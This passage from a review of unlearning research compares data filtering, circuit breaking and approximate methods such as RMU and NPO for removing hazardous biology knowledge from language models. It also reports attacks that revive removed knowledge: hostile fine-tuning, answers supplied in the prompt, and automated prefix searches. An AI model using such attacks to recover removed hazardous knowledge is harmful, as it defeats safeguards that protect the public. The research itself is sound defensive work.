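O'Brien and colleagues came closest to testing exact unlearning. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), some on the full data and some without documents flagged as related to biological threats. Their stricter filter took a list of terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set and discarded any document with two or more of those terms, which removed 8.42% of the main training data. A keyword filter will miss some relevant text and discard plenty that is harmless, so this is cruder than the perfect deletion that Shumailov and colleagues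 imagine. But the discarded documents had no influence on the weights, as exact unlearning guarantees.

Deep Ignorance first had to show that its data-filtered models lacked the knowledge, but the WMDP benchmark was easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, against 25% for blind guessing. The paper therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance. They also withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning (further training on a narrower body of text), which covered about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of biology.

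For the prompt test, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write multiple-choice questions about them. An expert should be able to answer the questions from memory, while a layperson should find them hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model took the test "closed-book" and then "open-book", with the relevant abstract in the prompt. The data-filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the model trained on everything, so reintroducing the knowledge through the prompt worked.

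It is also an easy case. The abstract contains the answer by design, so the test measures little more than reading comprehension. Someone who pastes in a protocol probably wants help with what it leaves out, and a model that can find a fact in an abstract might not be able to help with that. On the other hand, these were small models with no chat training, weaker than other open models of their size, so a current model could probably do more with the same passage.

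### Circuit breaking

One defence in the same study did stop models from using the abstract. *Circuit breaking* trains small add-on sets of weights at several layers of a model. The training aims to leave the model's activations unchanged on ordinary text, but to make them orthogonal (at right angles) to the original activations on forget-set text, so that later layers no longer receive the pattern they depend on. RMU is similar but pushes the activations towards one fixed random direction, while circuit breaking only pushes them away from their original direction.

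Models with circuit breaking, including data-filtered models to which O'Brien and colleagues added it, failed the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the data-filtered models showed no gain in the filtered knowledge. None of the defences withstood attacks that combined different techniques.

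### Models that approximate methods have altered

Peng and colleagues tested reintroduction after approximate unlearning and found nearly the opposite. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors, so that a model could not have learned the facts elsewhere. They took two small chat models that had learned these facts, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, and applied six unlearning methods to 5% of the facts. They then asked the models about the removed facts, first without the correct answer in the prompt and then with it. Another model graded the replies as right or wrong, and it agreed with a human grader on 97.5% of a sample of 120.

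All six methods reduced Gemma's ability to use the supplied answer, by 15.5% to 100%. Five did similar harm to Qwen. The exception was UNDIAL, which retrains the model towards altered answers and does not directly penalise the correct ones. RMU did the most damage of the methods that otherwise kept the models useful. The RMU version of Gemma got nothing right, and the RMU version of Qwen got 5% right. When asked how a Kuwaiti novelist used his homeland in his writing, with the answer supplied, the RMU version of Gemma repeated a single syllable. Other methods produced fluent but wrong answers. For example, a version treated with NPO, which trains a model to be less likely to give the original answers, placed an author's childhood in Tokyo when the answer in the prompt was Karachi.

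The term that Peng and colleagues add to training, so that a model can still use supplied text, comes last in this formula:

J = −λ₁·L(forget) + λ₂·L(retain) + λ₃·C

Training makes J small. L is the model's error, so the minus sign drives the error on the forget set up while the second term keeps the error on the retain set down. The λs set how much each part counts. The new term, C, is an average over the questions in the forget set:

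C = average of KL( p(· | q, c) ‖ p₀(· | q, c) )

Here q is a question and c is the text that answers it. The model in training assigns probabilities p to possible replies, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns p₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and is zero when they match. C therefore penalises the model for responding differently from the original when the answer is supplied. It does not constrain replies to questions asked without c, so the model can still fail those.

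They tried the extra term on three of the methods. The scores below are the share of answers marked correct before and after adding it.

| Model | Method | Answer in the prompt | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.19 → 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | RMU | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | UNDIAL | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.14 → 0.20 |
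| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.05 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.38 → 0.39 |

With the answer in the prompt, the average score across these three methods rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. RMU accounts for most of the rise, since the other two methods already averaged above 0.8 on Gemma and about 0.9 on Qwen. Forgetting stayed nearly as strong, though it weakened slightly with NPO. Scores recovered less with messier prompts. When the fact was in a long, noisy paragraph, RMU's score on Gemma rose from 0.01 to about 0.61.

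The experiment used made-up biographies and small models, and dangerous knowledge might behave differently. It still shows that an approximate unlearning method can block the reintroduction of removed knowledge through the prompt, and that a developer can largely turn this blocking off without restoring the forgotten facts.

### Prompts that only jog the memory

In two other studies, researchers put related examples in the prompt and mostly failed to revive the removed knowledge. The examples were not meant to supply the missing answers, so these failures are only weak evidence against ununlearning, in which a user does supply them.

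Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, made 100 successive removals from the model Yi-6B using gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. Accuracy on the forget set, a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code, fell from 78.9% to zero. Putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt raised accuracy to 0.01%. Fine-tuning on the forget set brought it back to 78.2%.

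The prompt could do little here, because the model had collapsed too completely to use any prompt. At a slightly gentler setting, the same procedure cut accuracy from 65.5% to 6.2% on material the model was supposed to keep, and from 39.6% to zero on school mathematics. But the collapsed model hadn't lost everything it once learned. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on an amount of unrelated text equal to the forget set, its accuracy on the forget set returned to 65.7%. Some of that recovery must be general language ability coming back, but unrelated text could hardly have taught the model the removed material.

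In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) applied five unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, then placed solved questions before each WMDP question. The solved questions came from WMDP, ordinary school and college biology, and a new set of safe questions close to the hazardous topics. Most of the altered models stayed near 25%, the score expected from guessing, and some did worse than they had without the solved questions.

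The exception was ELM, a method that trains a model to write about a subject as a novice would. After ELM, Zephyr's score on the biology questions rose from 26.6% to 39.7% with WMDP examples in the prompt, 47.1% with safe neighbouring examples and 55.8% with school and college biology examples. The original model scored 65.9%. The examples furthest from the removed subject helped most, so they can't have worked by supplying missing facts. ELM had evidently left much of the knowledge in place, and ordinary biology questions were enough to bring it out.

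Diamant and colleagues found more hidden knowledge by using an automated search for text to put before every question. On Llama-3-8B, this raised the biology score after unlearning with OrthoGrad from 27.4% to 62.5%, not far below the original 69.1%. After RMU, the score reached only 28.1%. A single text cannot contain the answers to every question, so this was revival too. They also tried an attack in which a second model writes the prompts, but dropped it because that model kept including clues to the answers, which spoiled the test for hidden knowledge. Researchers studying ununlearning would include such clues deliberately.

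### Damage to nearby knowledge

In the animal example, a developer could block the user's definition of a tiger only by also removing the model's knowledge of cats or zebras. Diamant and colleagues measured this kind of loss with their safe neighbouring questions. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 58.7% to 57.6% on MMLU, the usual check for side effects, and by about three points on school and college biology. On the safe questions nearest to the removed topic, it fell from 98% to 47%.

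All five methods lost at least 31 points on the biology set with both models. SimNPO on Zephyr lost the least, but it had also removed the least knowledge, leaving the model with 45.6% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

The biology set has only 100 questions. GPT-5.2 wrote them and other models checked them, but no biologist did. Sampling error on 100 questions is around ten points either way, far too small to explain a fall of 51. The quality of the questions is a bigger worry. They are supposed to be at doctoral level, yet two models that get only about 60% on MMLU scored 98% and 100% on them before unlearning. The questions may be easier than intended, or their wording may give the answers away. The matching cybersecurity set is more reassuring because a human expert checked it, and the RMU version of Zephyr fell from 96% to 46% on that set.

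It remains unclear whether leaving documents out of training does the same harm. O'Brien and colleagues saw only minor effects on general tests, including school and college biology. But RMU's damage to Zephyr barely showed on tests at that level, so they could also have missed a loss closer to the removed topic.

### Deducing a removed fact

Reconstruction requires a model to work out what it no longer holds, and the evidence on this is thin. The closest line of research asks whether a deleted fact still follows from the facts that remain. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, built an imaginary community of 100 people with 400 family relationships and 48 rules of kinship. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father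 is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce the third. (Stepchildren do not exist in this community.)

A fact is *deeply unlearned* when it can no longer be deduced from what the model still knows. In symbols, k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R), where k is the fact, K is everything the model knew, U is what the method removed, R is the set of deduction rules, and Ω is everything that can be deduced. To prevent a model from deducing a single fact, a developer may have to delete more than ten others. In tests of four methods on four models with 55 target facts, no method removed 80% of the facts needed to cut off a target while keeping 80% of everything else. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest, keeping 77% of everything else. Even after a method removes 80% of the necessary facts, the model may still be able to deduce the target.

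Later work uses real-world facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Fixed rules handle this kind of loose inference badly, so the paper proposes using a powerful language model as the adversary that deduces the removed fact.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, used larger models and facts about Harry Potter's world. For each of 100 target facts, they searched for chains of other facts that would support it. They then compared removing only the target, removing the target and every supporting fact they found, and removing the target and a *minimum cut*. A minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain, where facts the model holds more confidently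 have higher weights.

Scores range from 0, when the supporting chains are as strong as before, to 1, when all are broken. With one version of NPO on Gemma4-31B, removing the target alone scored 0.39 and left 93% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Removing all the support scored 1.00 but left only 20% unchanged. The minimum cut scored 0.58 and left 84% unchanged. The minimum cut did better on Qwen3.5-27B, scoring 0.88 and leaving 89% unchanged. But as the number of targets on Qwen rose from 50 to 200, the average score across methods fell from 0.99 to 0.73, and a hazardous field of science contains far more than 200 facts.

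The tiger problem therefore occurs in real models, and a developer who blocks the deduction often removes permitted knowledge too. But in all three papers, a set of rules or a separate model judges whether the deduction works. None of the papers tests whether the unlearned model can derive the rest from a user's description. They show that the facts needed for reconstruction often survive unlearning, but not that the model can combine them. Laboratory procedures are also very different from the family trees and novel characters in these tests, and the steps between known facts may be much harder to fill in.

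### Ignorance and damage

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could use a whole abstract placed in the prompt, but the RMU models that Peng and colleagues tested couldn't use a one-sentence answer. Ignorance doesn't explain the difference, since neither set of models could recall the material unaided. O'Brien and colleagues' models could use the abstract because leaving documents out of training did not damage their ability to read about the subject.

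Approximate methods start with a model that knows the material and train it to fail on that material, which also makes it worse at using the material when it appears in the prompt. Peng and colleagues trace how this happens with RMU's noise and with two other methods. Gradient ascent distorts how the model represents the words it is supposed to forget, so it handles them badly when a user supplies them. NPO makes the correct answer less probable, even when the answer is in the prompt. The extra term Peng and colleagues added restored the model's ability to use the supplied material and left the forgetting almost unchanged, so the two effects are distinct.

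Circuit breaking can stop a model from using information in its prompt, even when filtering its training data does not. O'Brien and colleagues had data-filtered models that could answer questions from an abstract in the prompt. When they applied circuit breaking to models that had missed the same documents in training, those models could no longer use the abstract.
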